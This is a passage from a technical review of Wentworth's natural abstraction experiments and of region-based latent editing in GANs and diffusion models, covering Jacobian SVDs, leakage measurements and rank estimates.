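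Another reader asked whether the distant neighbourhoods were necessary. They suggested that principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that vary most in a single set of variables, might give the same summary from neighbourhood 1 alone. The reader guessed that the first pattern would be something like the average of the whole neighbourhood and the second a difference between its top and bottom. Wentworth replied that the two methods should roughly agree if the neighbourhood is large enough to contain parts that are far from each other, because information shared between those parts is probably also shared with regions outside the neighbourhood. In a small neighbourhood, principal component analysis would also pick up internal detail that is not shared with those regions. He did not report a comparison, which would have been useful because the SVD of a covariance matrix favours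 patterns with high variance, and this could explain some of the match between targets.

The network also contains nothing that adjusts many parts to hold a quantity steady, as an animal or a thermostat does. Wentworth expected the quantity controlled by such a system to be a natural abstraction, because information about it would be available in many places, but he had not worked out the math.

### Why the linear method did not extend to simulations

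Wentworth hoped to apply the method to more realistic systems by treating them as linear over small regions. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a progress report from September 2021, explains why this failed. An abstraction consists of the information that chaos leaves intact, as in the box of gas, but a system is chaotic because of its large-scale behaviour. Its path may loop far away and return very close to where it started, and a linear approximation around the starting point misses the loop. The approximation can show how quickly neighbouring paths separate within the small region, but not which information will eventually be lost.

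An image generator may avoid part of this problem because its training pictures come from a world where chaos has already erased much of the detail. The network can learn the regularities that remain without simulating the process that erased the rest. But the network's Jacobian is still only a local approximation.

Wentworth went back to theory, and his main result was what he calls the Telephone Theorem. As one moves outwards through successive layers around some part of a system, information about that part cannot increase, so it eventually levels off. The theorem shows that any information that survives indefinitely must be carried by quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of the system. A computer program can search for such quantities more easily than it can calculate whole probability distributions.

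The 2022 update to *The Plan* says that Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and that this "basically did not work". Wentworth had also hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by the middle of that year, but did not. Neither he nor Andrade had written up the Game of Life attempt, so it is unclear whether the algorithm failed or the system has no small summaries to find.

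### Two classifiers and a few difficult digits

The second experiment addressed the claim that different learners arrive at the same summaries. *The Pragmascope Idea* proposes a "pragmascope", an instrument that would list the concepts a trained network has learned. As a first step, Wentworth suggested comparing everything one network has learned with everything another has, without yet dividing it into separate concepts.

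He imagined two image classifiers with different architectures that both learn the same training pictures perfectly. Such networks usually have more parameters than the data can determine, so many settings of the parameters work equally well. Some changes to the parameters therefore leave the network's error almost unchanged, while others raise it steeply. Wentworth treated the steep directions as a record of what the network had learned. The test has three steps:

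1. Choose a steep direction in the first network, and calculate a small change to the training pictures that would move its trained parameters that way.
2. Calculate how the same change to the pictures would move the trained parameters of the second network.
3. Check whether that movement lies along the steep directions of the second network.

Wentworth predicted that it approximately would.

The calculation depends on the fact that training ends at a minimum of the loss L(θ, x), where θ stands for the parameters and x for all the training data. At a minimum, the gradient ∂L/∂θ is zero. If the data change by dx, the parameters must change by some dθ that keeps the gradient at zero, so

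(∂²L/∂θ²) dθ = −(∂²L/∂θ∂x) dx.

The matrix on the left is the Hessian of the loss, and its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the steep directions.

Wentworth tried this on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. A handful of pictures that the network misclassified, or barely classified correctly, dominated all the effects. The match he was looking for turned out not to be very relevant.

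The usual loss function for classifiers makes this outcome likely. With two classes, each picture's contribution to the Hessian is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. The weight is 0.25 when that probability is 50 per cent and about 0.0001 when it is 99.99 per cent. Other things being equal, a picture the network can't classify therefore counts 2,500 times as much as one it classifies confidently. A reader suggested reweighting the pictures to correct for this. Wentworth thought something like that might work, but he had spent little time on it before moving on to generators.

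Even a better-behaved version of the test would have been hard to interpret. One reader noted that many changes to the pictures can have the same effect on a network. If all the pictures have a white background, one classifier may use an arbitrary combination of background pixels to set its average output, and a second classifier need not use the same one. The test could then fail even if both networks had learned the same concepts. Another reader argued that the test could also succeed too easily, because two networks with no training error behave alike on the training pictures, and this alone could make their Hessians similar. The MNIST result is therefore very weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

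### A small generator of handwritten digits

In the third experiment, Wentworth applied the hypothesis directly to a generator's images. He described the experiment in a reply to a reader of *The Pragmascope Idea* and later said the network was a small MNIST one. He took the SVD of the Jacobian of the image with respect to the latent vector and made two comparisons.

In one experiment, Wentworth compared two separately trained generators. The fifth entry in one network's latent vector bears no relation to the fifth entry in the other's, so he compared the pixel patterns they produce instead. He searched for a latent vector in each network that produced approximately the same picture, then looked at which patterns a small change in each network's input could add to it. Patterns with large singular values are the picture's local degrees of freedom, while small input changes can barely produce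 patterns with singular values near zero. In a picture of a 7, for example, one might expect a strong pattern to tilt or thicken the stroke, and a dot in an empty corner to be nearly impossible to add. The two networks roughly agreed on the degrees of freedom.

The other comparison was the two-part test on nonadjacent chunks of one image. Wentworth wrote that the prediction that the chunks would share only a few strong latent directions was "basically correct", and the 2022 update of *The Plan* says the experiment worked "quite well".

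His reply, which calls the work "rough heuristic testing", does not include:

- the number of entries in the latent vector
- the singular values, or the threshold that separated strong directions from weak ones
- the number of pictures and the size and position of the chunks
- any measure of how closely the two networks agreed, or of how much covariance between chunks remained once the shared directions were fixed.

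The length of the latent vector matters a great deal. If it had only ten entries and each chunk responded strongly to five directions, two unrelated chunks would have an average squared cosine of 0.5 by chance, compared with about 0.01 for a latent vector of 512 entries. Using MNIST digits also makes success easier, because a digit is usually one or two pen strokes on an empty background, so even chunks that don't touch often contain parts of the same stroke.

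Wentworth does not appear to have published code or singular-value plots for this experiment, so the positive result for the small generator rests on a short description. Nobody seems to have replicated it, and *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on the agenda. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment and publish the numbers, but we can't determine from it how few directions the chunks shared.

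Readers raised two further difficulties. First, networks that work very differently inside can behave alike on the same data, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Wentworth had already acknowledged that the experiment revealed little about the insides of networks. Second, one reader argued that the natural abstraction hypothesis guarantees that what a network has learned is somewhere inside it, but not that people can easily extract it. Wentworth thought the theory suggests a fairly convenient form for this information, although he didn't yet know how to connect that form to the parts of an actual network.

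### The image editor

Wentworth thought the biggest problem with his earlier theory was that it handled approximation poorly. By the end of 2023, he and Lorell had solved this problem by developing natural latents. They then decided to build an image editor, so that users' reactions would show how well the theory worked in practice. The editor would find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users change them.

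Others had built similar tools, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better than those tools' variables, so that an edit would feel like directly changing something in the scene. An editor is a demanding test of whether these summaries are the concepts people use, because a user can tell immediately whether a control changes one recognisable thing.

They worked on it for three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024, trying the easiest and crudest option at every step. Wentworth knew that making even a basically correct theory work in practice usually takes many rounds of revision. He thought the quick approach might happen to succeed, and that they would at least learn something if it failed.

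The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from it. Wentworth wrote at the end of 2024 that both of them now considered the project a fairly major mistake. When a quick project combines many shortcuts, a poor result does not show whether the theory or one of the shortcuts is to blame.

In the discussion that followed, a reader asked how this fit with the earlier report that the generator experiment had worked quite well. Wentworth answered that the two experiments had been about equally successful, but the standard had changed. This time they wanted to move one person's head, whereas on MNIST it had been enough to move anything in a natural way.

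This answer makes the MNIST result look less impressive. A well-trained generator produces a plausible picture from almost any latent vector, so most small steps will change the picture in a natural-looking way. To move one head, an editor must find a step that moves that head and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

The SVD does not generally do this, even when it finds all the right directions. Suppose raising z₁ turns a head and changes two pixels by (1, 0), while raising z₂ moves a lamp and changes the same pixels by (0.6, 0.8). The Jacobian has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Its input directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with singular values of about 1.26 and 0.63. Each direction changes z₁ and z₂ by amounts of equal size, so it both turns the head and moves the lamp. This happens because the SVD gives perpendicular directions of greatest and least change, regardless of which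 changes people consider separate. A user with one slider for each direction could turn the head alone only by combining the two sliders in exactly the right proportion.

We do not know whether the editor had this problem. Wentworth did not say how it located the natural latents or whether it used region Jacobians, and he gave no measurements of its edits. We therefore cannot treat its failure as a failed test of the region comparison. But because the editor failed, the project produced no good evidence that natural latents in a full-size generator correspond to things like heads.

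### Later work and the change of focus in 2025

Wentworth and Lorell returned to theory for much of 2024. They also spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics, hoping to build a faster and more accurate simulator, but had produced nothing notable by the end of the year. At that point they were working on another project with an image generator and said they might write more about it. No write-up appears to have followed.

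Two years earlier, *The Plan* had warned that when theory advances faster than expected and practice more slowly, the theory may be losing touch with reality. Wentworth considered the difference small at the time. In late 2024 a reader reminded him of the warning and worried that getting good results on real networks would be most of the difficulty. He replied that practice had since gone about as he had expected, and that he worried more that findings about current networks would not apply to future ones. Another reader suggested trying the ideas on extremely large image models, because scale sometimes makes a network's representations less muddled. Others expected larger networks to be harder to interpret.

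The 2025 update of *The Plan* reports no results from an image generator. Wentworth and Lorell continued to publish some work on natural latents, but they mainly searched for what the update calls the next foothold, another piece of rigorous theory to build on. The search has two parts. In the "territory-first" part, which accounts for most of their work so far, they look for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions suit those systems. In the "mind-first" part, which they describe as much less developed, they would train several kinds of network on data from the physical world and look for similarities in how the networks represent it.

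Two of the open problems in the update apply directly to images. Natural latents specify which information distant parts of a system share, but reveal much less about how a network or a person would represent it. The researchers also do not know how to generate the details of a small region given the shared information, because they would first need a realistic sample of the region's boundary and have no general method for producing one.

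## Can one region of a GAN image be changed without changing the rest?

One region of a GAN image can largely be changed without changing the rest. In 2021 and 2022, researchers built editors that close the eyes or mouth of a GAN portrait while the rest of the picture looks almost the same. The edits still caused some change outside the chosen region, and closing one eye without the other was difficult. The researchers wanted useful edits and did not test for natural abstractions, but their work is relevant because an editor has to separate the latent directions that affect only one region from those that also affect the rest of the picture.

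### How many latent directions matter

*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) measures how strongly each latent direction changes the whole image. It uses the matrix H = JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J and eigenvalues are the squared singular values. For a small latent step δ, the squared change in the image is δᵀHδ.

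They measured this change with LPIPS, a distance that compares an image-recognition network's responses to two pictures and roughly matches human judgements of similarity. J therefore includes the derivatives of that network. The choice of distance made little difference, since matrices based on pixel differences or another standard similarity measure correlated with the LPIPS ones at 0.94 to 0.99 on average.

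Wang and Ponce tested seven GAN architectures, mostly at 100 to 1,000 random latent vectors each. The eigenvalues spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. The table gives the number of directions that account for 99 per cent and 99.999 per cent of their sum in some of the generators:

| Generator | Latent numbers | Directions for 99% | Directions for 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, many kinds of object | 256 | 10 | 224 |
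| Progressive GAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 450 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, from z | 512 | 7 | 78 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, from w | 512 | 153 | 506 |

StyleGAN2 first converts the latent vector z into a second list of 512 numbers, w, and then makes the picture from w. The last two rows describe the same generator, but its effective rank is 7 when measured from z and 153 when measured from w. The conversion stretches some directions far more than others, so the entries of w don't vary independently and equally. The effective rank depends on the choice of input as well as on the threshold.

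Random steps in latent space make this inequality hard to see, because each step mixes strong and weak directions. Wang and Ponce calculate that the rate of image change varies much less across random directions than across eigenvectors. For BigGAN, which has 256 latent numbers, the variance across random directions is less than one per cent of the variance across eigenvectors. They also shuffled the weights within each layer, and most of the shuffled networks had flatter spectra and smaller top eigenvalues than the trained ones. Training therefore accounts for at least part of the inequality.

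The leading directions were similar from one image to another. To measure this, Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors at one latent vector, computed how strongly each would change the image at a second latent vector, and correlated the logarithms of these strengths with the logarithms of the second image's own eigenvalues. The average correlation was 0.93 for BigGAN and between 0.62 and 0.73 for z in the StyleGAN models. Taking logarithms gives the many weak directions a large influence, and BigGAN's correlation falls to 0.66 without this step. The measure also depends partly on how unequal the eigenvalues are, and some shuffled networks scored highly too.

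A direction that strongly changes the image need not correspond to a concept. In a study with 185 participants, 93.5 per cent saw a change along the top ten eigenvectors, compared with 48.5 per cent along the bottom ten, even though the steps along the top ten were five to ten times smaller. But participants found random directions perpendicular to the top 15 just as easy to describe as the top ten.

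These figures are for whole images, so they do not show how many directions two regions share. If regions A and B together make up the picture and we measure change in pixels, then JᵀJ = J_AᵀJ_A + J_BᵀJ_B. A direction that affects only a few pixels adds little to the total. A direction that closes the eyes could therefore fall within the last one per cent, even if it transforms the eye region.

### Removing the directions that change the background

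In 2021, Zhu, Feng and colleagues, in *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, introduced LowRankGAN, which uses a separate matrix for each region. To edit region A while preserving the background B, it works as follows:

1. Compute the region Jacobian J_A and form M_A = J_AᵀJ_A.
2. Split M_A into a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S, most of whose entries are zero.
3. Take the SVD of L. The singular vectors with nonzero singular values are the directions that change A.
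4. Do the same for B, and let the columns of B₁ be the directions that change the background.
5. Choose a direction v that changes A, and remove the part of it that also changes B, which leaves p = (I − B₁B₁ᵀ)v.

The last step projects v onto the background's null space, the set of latent directions that leave the background unchanged to first order. Chen and colleagues later used the same projection in diffusion models.

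If v has length one, the length of p is the sine of the angle between v and the subspace that changes the background. In the earlier example with three latent numbers, z₁ brightens both regions, z₂ affects only A and z₃ affects only B. The projection reduces a step along z₁ to zero but leaves a step along z₂ unchanged, so it discards the shared directions that a search for natural abstractions is meant to find. If a direction remains after the projection and still changes A strongly, then A has some variation of its own.

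Step 2 is necessary because the measured matrices have full rank, so strictly speaking there is no null space. Zhu and colleagues assume that sparse noise hides a matrix of lower rank. They recover it by minimising

‖L‖* + γ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M,

where ‖L‖* is the sum of L's singular values and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of S. The first term favours a low rank, the second favours a sparse S, and the weight γ sets the balance. They chose γ = 1/60 because it gave good edits. A smaller γ enlarges the null space and allows stronger edits, but at 1/80 adding a smile also slightly changed one man's eyes.

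Zhu and colleagues also tried the projection without the low-rank step. They used only background eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 10⁻⁷ as the null space, and after the projection they could not edit any region. So in their tests, no usable edit left the background unchanged to that precision. The successful edits used directions that slightly affect the background but that the low-rank step treats as having no effect.

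A large background null space may consist mostly of directions that change nothing visible anywhere in the image. To show that a region varies independently, we therefore also have to check that some directions in the null space change the region strongly, and state how much background change we are willing to ignore.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, questioned the assumption of sparse noise. If the assumption were right, the estimated rank should level off over some range of γ, but it kept falling as they reduced γ, until S was more than half the size of the original matrix. They tested StyleGAN2's conversion of z into w rather than image regions, so the result does not directly refute the region analysis. Their own method assumes Gaussian noise and uses statistical tests to decide which singular values to keep.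 But it first needs a cut-off for very small values, and changing this cut-off also changes the estimated rank.

### Maximising the ratio of foreground to background change

*Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, whose authors include several of the LowRankGAN researchers, criticises the earlier method as too sensitive to its settings. The new method, ReSeFa, looks for the latent step n that changes the foreground f the most relative to the background b. It maximises

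(nᵀJ_fᵀJ_f n) / (nᵀJ_bᵀJ_b n).

This is equivalent to fixing the background change at 1 and maximising the foreground change. At the maximum, the derivative of nᵀJ_fᵀJ_f n − λ(nᵀJ_bᵀJ_b n − 1) with respect to n is zero, which gives the generalised eigenvalue problem

J_fᵀJ_f n = λJ_bᵀJ_b n.

Each eigenvalue λ is the ratio of foreground to background change along its eigenvector, so the eigenvector with the largest λ is the best local edit.

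In the worked example, with A as the foreground and B as the background, J_fᵀJ_f is diagonal with entries 18, 2 and 0, and J_bᵀJ_b is diagonal with entries 8, 0 and 2. The ratio is 18/8 = 2.25 for z₁ and 0 for z₃. z₂ doesn't affect the background, so its ratio is 2/0 and the background matrix has no inverse.

ReSeFa solves this by adding a small constant a to every diagonal entry of J_bᵀJ_b. It sets a to 0.001 times the matrix's trace, which is the sum of the background eigenvalues. Here the trace is 10, so a = 0.01, and the ratios become about 2.25 for z₁ and 200 for z₂. ReSeFa would choose z₂, although z₁ changes region A three times as much.

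The researchers describe ReSeFa as having no hyperparameters, but the value of a acts as a gradual threshold. If a direction's background eigenvalue is much smaller than a, the method treats the direction as if it barely changed the background. In the table, the last 359 eigenvalues for StyleGAN2's w together make up one per cent of the sum. If the background eigenvalues were as unequal, at most ten of the last 359 could exceed a, so the method would treat nearly all of those directions this way.

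### How much still changed outside the region

Zhu and colleagues measured LowRankGAN's leakage as the mean squared change in pixels outside the edited region and its immediate surroundings. The projection reduced leakage by 29 per cent when they closed the eyes (from 0.0014 to 0.00099) and by 68 per cent when they closed the mouth (from 0.00063 to 0.00020). The comparison is fair only if the eyes or mouth closed equally far with and without the projection, since a weaker edit also leaks less.

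The ReSeFa researchers compared their method with LowRankGAN and with StyleSpace, which controls individual channels inside StyleGAN and uses segmentation masks to find the right ones. The mean squared change outside the region, in units of 0.0001, was:

| Edit | StyleSpace | LowRankGAN | ReSeFa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the eyes | 2.31 | 5.61 | 2.51 |
| Closing the mouth | 2.43 | 4.96 | 2.11 |
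| Adding lipstick | 0.63 | 8.44 | 1.53 |
| Enlarging the nose | 0.98 | 5.52 | 1.64 |

ReSeFa leaked 55 to 82 per cent less than LowRankGAN, so much of LowRankGAN's leakage came from its choice of direction rather than an unavoidable link between the regions. ReSeFa's own leakage may be partly avoidable too, since StyleSpace did better on three of the four edits. StyleSpace's advantage with the eyes may come partly from weaker edits, because it changed the pixels there comparatively little. It also preserved the person's identity less well, scoring 0.51 to ReSeFa's 0.83 on a face-recognition measure of similarity before and after closing the eyes.

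Some leakage occurs because the Jacobian describes only the effects of small steps. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that changes one feature while keeping another fixed. The features can be pixels in a region or the outputs of another network, such as the 512 numbers a face-recognition model uses to represent identity. The method first finds directions that barely affect the fixed feature, then chooses the ones that change the other feature the most. After each step, it recomputes both Jacobians and adjusts its path.

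The method was tested on 50 random faces, with the goal of changing the hairstyle or facial geometry while preserving identity. Recomputing the directions as the edit progressed preserved identity better than continuing in a straight line, without reducing the intended changes. A straight-line edit can therefore make two features look more closely linked than they are.

Recomputing did not remove all the leakage. In generated living rooms, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to keep the pixels in a box around a piece of furniture fixed while changing the rest of the room over ten steps. The furniture often moved slightly at each step, and sometimes its style changed. They concluded that one cannot always keep part of a room exactly the same and still get varied surroundings, because the generator's features are entangled.

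This is better evidence of coupling than LowRankGAN's leakage, but their threshold may also contribute to the result. They keep enough directions to account for 99 per cent of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the fixed feature's JᵀJ, and treat the rest as harmless. These eigenvalues are already squared changes, so a direction can count as harmless even if it alters the furniture almost a third as much as the strongest direction does.

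### Two eyes, one direction

Neither LowRankGAN nor ReSeFa can easily close one eye while keeping the other open, which is the clearest sign that distant regions are coupled. The eyes do not touch, so a detail that crosses a shared border cannot explain this. We would expect this if the strong directions for opening and closing the eyes change both eyes together, and no comparably strong direction changes either eye alone.

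The coupling between the eyes may reflect the training photographs. Zhu and colleagues used a face-parsing model to search FFHQ, the 70,000 portraits used to train the face generator, and found only 564 with closed eyes. Winks are presumably even rarer. The generator may have learned that eyes close together, or it may have seen too few winks to learn how to produce them. In either case, the coupling would come from the portraits in this collection, not from a limit on how human eyelids move.

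Other failures are harder to interpret. ReSeFa also has difficulty with a single nostril or tooth, and it does not readily find a direction for head pose even when the user marks a large region. LowRankGAN cannot open a mouth naturally while the chin stays still, but the mouth and chin are adjacent and move with the same jaw, and Wentworth's test excludes such neighbours.

LowRankGAN also provides some evidence that parts of one object share a direction. When Zhu and colleagues marked different patches of a car's body, they found almost the same direction for changing its colour. One patch was enough to find a quantity the whole body shares, which resembles redundancy, although with small patches they had to protect the background less strictly. The directions also worked on other images. A direction found in one portrait for closing the eyes closed them in about 90 per cent of 10,000 others.

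The editing methods do not show which distant regions share a latent direction, because they normally treat everything outside the marked region as background. One could test this with ReSeFa by using the left eye as the foreground and only the right eye as the background. Directions with a ratio of left-eye to right-eye change near 1 would change both eyes equally, while those with a much higher ratio would mainly change the left eye. To first order, no latent step could exceed the largest ratio ReSeFa finds, so a low maximum would show that the coupling comes from the generator and not from a failed search.

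## What do the regions of a diffusion model's image have in common?

Researchers have found some latent directions in diffusion models that change a whole portrait and others that mainly change its eyes or mouth. It is less clear how many directions the regions share. The most closely related published method requires the user to set this number in advance. Other researchers have measured the rank of the denoiser's Jacobian for whole images, and this rank depends strongly on the noise level.

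### Which Jacobian to take

A GAN has an obvious Jacobian to study. A diffusion model runs its denoiser many times, so one has to choose both a noise level and an input at which to compute the Jacobian.

Chen and colleagues differentiate the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, x̂₀, with respect to the noisy image, xₜ. The resulting Jacobian is square because both images have the same number of pixel values.

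Haas and colleagues and Kouzelis and colleagues instead differentiate with respect to an inner layer. Their denoisers are U-Nets, which shrink the image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarge it again. The narrowest layer, called h-space, has 512 features at each point of an 8 by 8 grid. H-space is better organised for editing than the initial noise. Haas and colleagues found a direction that adds a smile by averaging the differences between smiling and unsmiling portraits. This took only a few labelled examples in h-space, compared with more than 200 in the initial noise.

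A U-Net also has skip connections that carry information around its narrowest layer, so h-space does not determine the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space features of two portraits and kept the noise the same, attributes such as gender were swapped but the backgrounds were not. An h-space Jacobian therefore misses anything that two regions share only through the skip connections. In a model of small photographs, Chen and colleagues found that x̂₀ responds much more weakly to h-space than to the noisy image.

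The Jacobian with respect to the noisy image has a direct statistical meaning. For an ideal denoiser, differentiating E[x₀ | xₜ] gives

J = (αₜ/σₜ²) Cov[x₀ | xₜ].

The entry of J that links a pixel in the left iris to one in the right iris is proportional to their covariance among the clean images that could have produced xₜ. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so J should be too. Chen and colleagues checked this on a trained network and found good symmetry at noise levels below 0.1 and between 0.6 and 0.7, on a scale where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise.

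Neither Jacobian describes the whole generator. In deterministic sampling, a step from noise level t to a lower level s computes

xₛ = (σₛ/σₜ)xₜ + (αₛ − αₜσₛ/σₜ)x̂₀,

so the Jacobian of that step is (σₛ/σₜ)I + (αₛ − αₜσₛ/σₜ)J. Suppose J maps some direction to zero. A change along it leaves the current estimate of the clean image as it was, but the change survives the step, reduced by the factor σₛ/σₜ. The denoiser may then respond to it at the next noise level. A direction with no effect at one noise level can therefore still alter the finished picture.

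The Jacobian of the whole process is the product of the Jacobians of all the steps. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) argues that this product is usually close to a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. This would explain why a coarse edit to a half-denoised image tends to keep its approximate position and colour in the final image.

### Masking the denoiser's output

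Haas and colleagues find directions for one region by masking the rest of the denoiser's output and differentiating with respect to h-space, which gives a region Jacobian. Their denoiser predicts the noise instead of the clean image, but with xₜ fixed, the derivatives of the two predictions differ only by a constant factor, so the singular vectors are the same.

They worked mainly with a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Even without a mask, the Jacobian at a single portrait gave directions that opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. Principal component analysis of the h-space features of many portraits mostly found changes to the whole face, such as pose, age and gender. The smile was the only local change it isolated, probably because closed eyes account for little of the variation across many faces.

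A direction found in one portrait produced similar changes in others when the researchers applied it at the same strength. They show this with example pictures and give no success rate. In models trained on churches and bedrooms, the directions were harder to interpret. The face model has an advantage because its training portraits are aligned, so the eyes are always in roughly the same place.

Masking selects directions that strongly change the chosen region, regardless of their effect elsewhere. A direction that turns the whole head would therefore rank highly when the chosen region is the eyes.

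### Splitting joint from individual directions

Kouzelis and colleagues address this problem with JIVE, the method described earlier for splitting matrices into joint and individual components. They divide the image into regions that together cover it, and write the Jacobian of each region i as

Jᵢ ≈ Cᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the joint component and Aᵢ the individual one. They also require that no direction belong to the individual spaces of all the regions at once. This still allows two regions out of three to share an individual direction.

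Let J, C and A be the matrices formed by stacking the Jacobians, the joint components and the individual components of all the regions. The method minimises the sum of the squared entries of J − C − A, with the rank of C fixed at r_C and the rank of each Aᵢ fixed at r_A. In practice, it works as follows:

1. Convert a real portrait to noise by running the sampling process backwards, then denoise it until 60 per cent of the noise schedule remains.
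2. Reduce each region's Jacobian to its 50 strongest h-space directions, weighted by their singular values.
3. Stack these matrices and take the best approximation of rank r_C. This is the first estimate of the joint component.
4. Subtract each region's joint part, remove anything that remains along the joint directions, and keep the best approximation of rank r_A. This is the region's individual component.
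5. Subtract the individual components from the original matrices, and repeat from step 3 until the result stops changing.

To edit a picture, the researchers add one of the resulting directions to the h-space features at every denoising step.

The researchers set both ranks by hand (r_C = 30 and r_A = 5) because they expected more global than local kinds of variation. They compared several settings on an edit that opens the eyes. With a low joint rank or a high individual rank, the edit also changed the mouth and a hairband.

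Some of the 30 joint directions may not be shared, because step 3 selects the strongest directions of the stacked matrix and the algorithm doesn't check that every region responds to them. In the earlier example with three latent numbers, only z₁ affects both regions. With a joint rank of one, the algorithm correctly puts z₁ in the joint component. With a joint rank of two, it also has to include z₂, z₃ or a mixture of them. The fit is perfect in both cases, so we can't detect the wrongly included direction from the error. The algorithm also doesn't rescale the regions, so a large background can influence the choice of joint directions more than a small mouth.

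The edits show that the split separates broad changes from narrow ones. Joint directions altered the eyes and mouth together in one portrait and the apparent gender of the subject in a painting. Individual directions closed the eyes, shifted the gaze, thickened the eyebrows, added a smile or changed the colour of the lips. In a model that generates churches, they changed the windows or the ground. Without the split, a direction for the lips also altered one person's glasses and cheeks, and a direction for a church window altered the building behind it.

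Kouzelis and colleagues measured locality on 5,000 portraits as the size of the pixel change outside the region divided by its size inside, so lower values are better. They compared their method with that of Haas and colleagues, which they applied without a mask:

| Edit | Whole-image Jacobian | Region Jacobian | Region Jacobian with JIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the eyes | 5.18 | 3.66 | 2.87 |
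| Adding a smile | 4.30 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Reddening the lips | 6.61 | 4.32 | 3.26 |
| Changing the gaze | 4.05 | 3.53 | 3.07 |

Restricting the Jacobian to a region reduced the ratio by 13 to 35 per cent, and JIVE reduced it by a further 13 to 25 per cent. The first comparison is less exact because the whole-image directions came from different portraits. All the directions in the last column came from a single portrait, so these figures are also numerical evidence of carry-over, which Haas and colleagues did not give.

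Every ratio in the table is above 1, so more changed outside the region than inside it, partly because the outside is much larger. Suppose the eyes take up five per cent of the picture and we measure change by the square root of the summed squared differences. A ratio of 3 then means that the average squared change per pixel is about half as large outside the region as inside. That is still a lot for an edit that looks local. Some of it may come from small errors in converting the real portraits to noise and back, and some from applying one portrait's directions to other people.

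These edits don't test whether two distant features, such as the left and right eye, share anything, because the researchers treated both eyes as one region. A joint direction also doesn't necessarily correspond to a single recognisable quantity. Haas and colleagues found directions from labelled portraits and used CLIP, an image-and-text model, to score what changed when they moved along them. Their glasses direction changed the age score by 0.68 and the glasses score by only 0.32. After they removed the parts of this direction that lay along the directions for other attributes, the effect on age fell to 0.13 and the effect on glasses rose to 0.38, but the effect on hats also rose, from 0.14 to 0.36. The link with age may come from the training portraits, if the older people in them wear glasses more often.

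### How the rank changes with the noise level

Chen and colleagues measured the rank of J instead of choosing it. They defined the rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to more than 98 per cent (0.99 squared) of the total, and divided it by the number of pixel values. They averaged this ratio over 15 random starting noises for each of several networks: a U-Net trained on small photographs, transformer-based networks trained on faces and on many kinds of object, and DeepFloyd IF, which generates pictures from text.

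The ratio followed a U-shape in all of them. It was close to 1 for almost clean images and almost pure noise, and below 0.1 at noise levels from 0.2 to 0.7. The exact minimum varied with the network and the data. For editing, the researchers chose levels between 0.5 and 0.7, where the rank is near its lowest and the denoiser is close to linear.

The rank is high at low noise because the best estimate of an almost clean picture is the picture itself, which makes J close to the identity matrix. The high rank near pure noise is more surprising. Chen and colleagues prove that if the images lie on a few low-dimensional subspaces, with a Gaussian distribution on each, the ideal denoiser has low rank at every noise level. They acknowledge that their measurements depart from this at both ends. Near pure noise, the likely reason is that the network predicts the noise, and calculating x̂₀ from that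 prediction requires dividing by αₜ, which is almost zero. This magnifies small errors in every direction.

Even the low values allow many directions. For a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture, a tenth of the full rank is 1,229 directions. The measurement covers the whole picture, so it includes directions that affect only one region. It therefore sets an upper limit on the number of directions that regions can share, and that limit is far above 30.

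### The region test in LOCO Edit

Chen and colleagues used the low rank to build an editor called LOCO Edit. It takes one of the region's strongest directions and removes any part that lies along the five strongest background directions, using the same projection as LowRankGAN. It then adds the result to the noisy image once, at a single noise level, and denoises as usual.

Human evaluators judged whether each edit changed the intended feature and preserved the rest of the image. LOCO Edit succeeded in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 32 to 55 per cent for the five other methods. Edits were less local without the projection, which is evidence that some strong directions affect both the region and its surroundings. But removing five directions cannot establish that the region is independent of the background, because the background may respond to hundreds more. The evaluators' ratings show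 only that any remaining changes were usually too small to count as a failure.

When the researchers applied directions from one image to others, they worked 91 per cent of the time. In this method, a direction is a pattern the size of the picture. The patterns for eyes, lips and noses were shaped like those features. They still worked when the target face was moderately displaced, but they had almost no effect on a picture without the corresponding feature. Directions may therefore transfer well between portraits partly because the features are in similar places.

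The noise level also affected what the edits changed. High levels gave coarser edits and low levels finer ones.

### Using spectral gaps to decide where the rank ends

Any percentage threshold, including 98 per cent, is arbitrary. A more principled option is to look for a spectral gap, a sudden drop in the ordered singular values or eigenvalues, and count only the values above it. *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2024) calculates when such gaps should appear as a diffusion model removes noise.

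They analyse the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. When αₜ = 1, the score equals (x̂₀ − xₜ)/σₜ², so a gap in its Jacobian corresponds to a gap in the denoiser's. If the data are Gaussian and vary along some direction with variance γ, their formula means that the ideal denoiser multiplies a small change along that direction by

g = γ / (γ + σₜ²).

This is the square of the weight w used earlier to compare regions with pixel noise. For a GAN, we have to add that noise to the calculation, but in a diffusion model it comes from the noise level.

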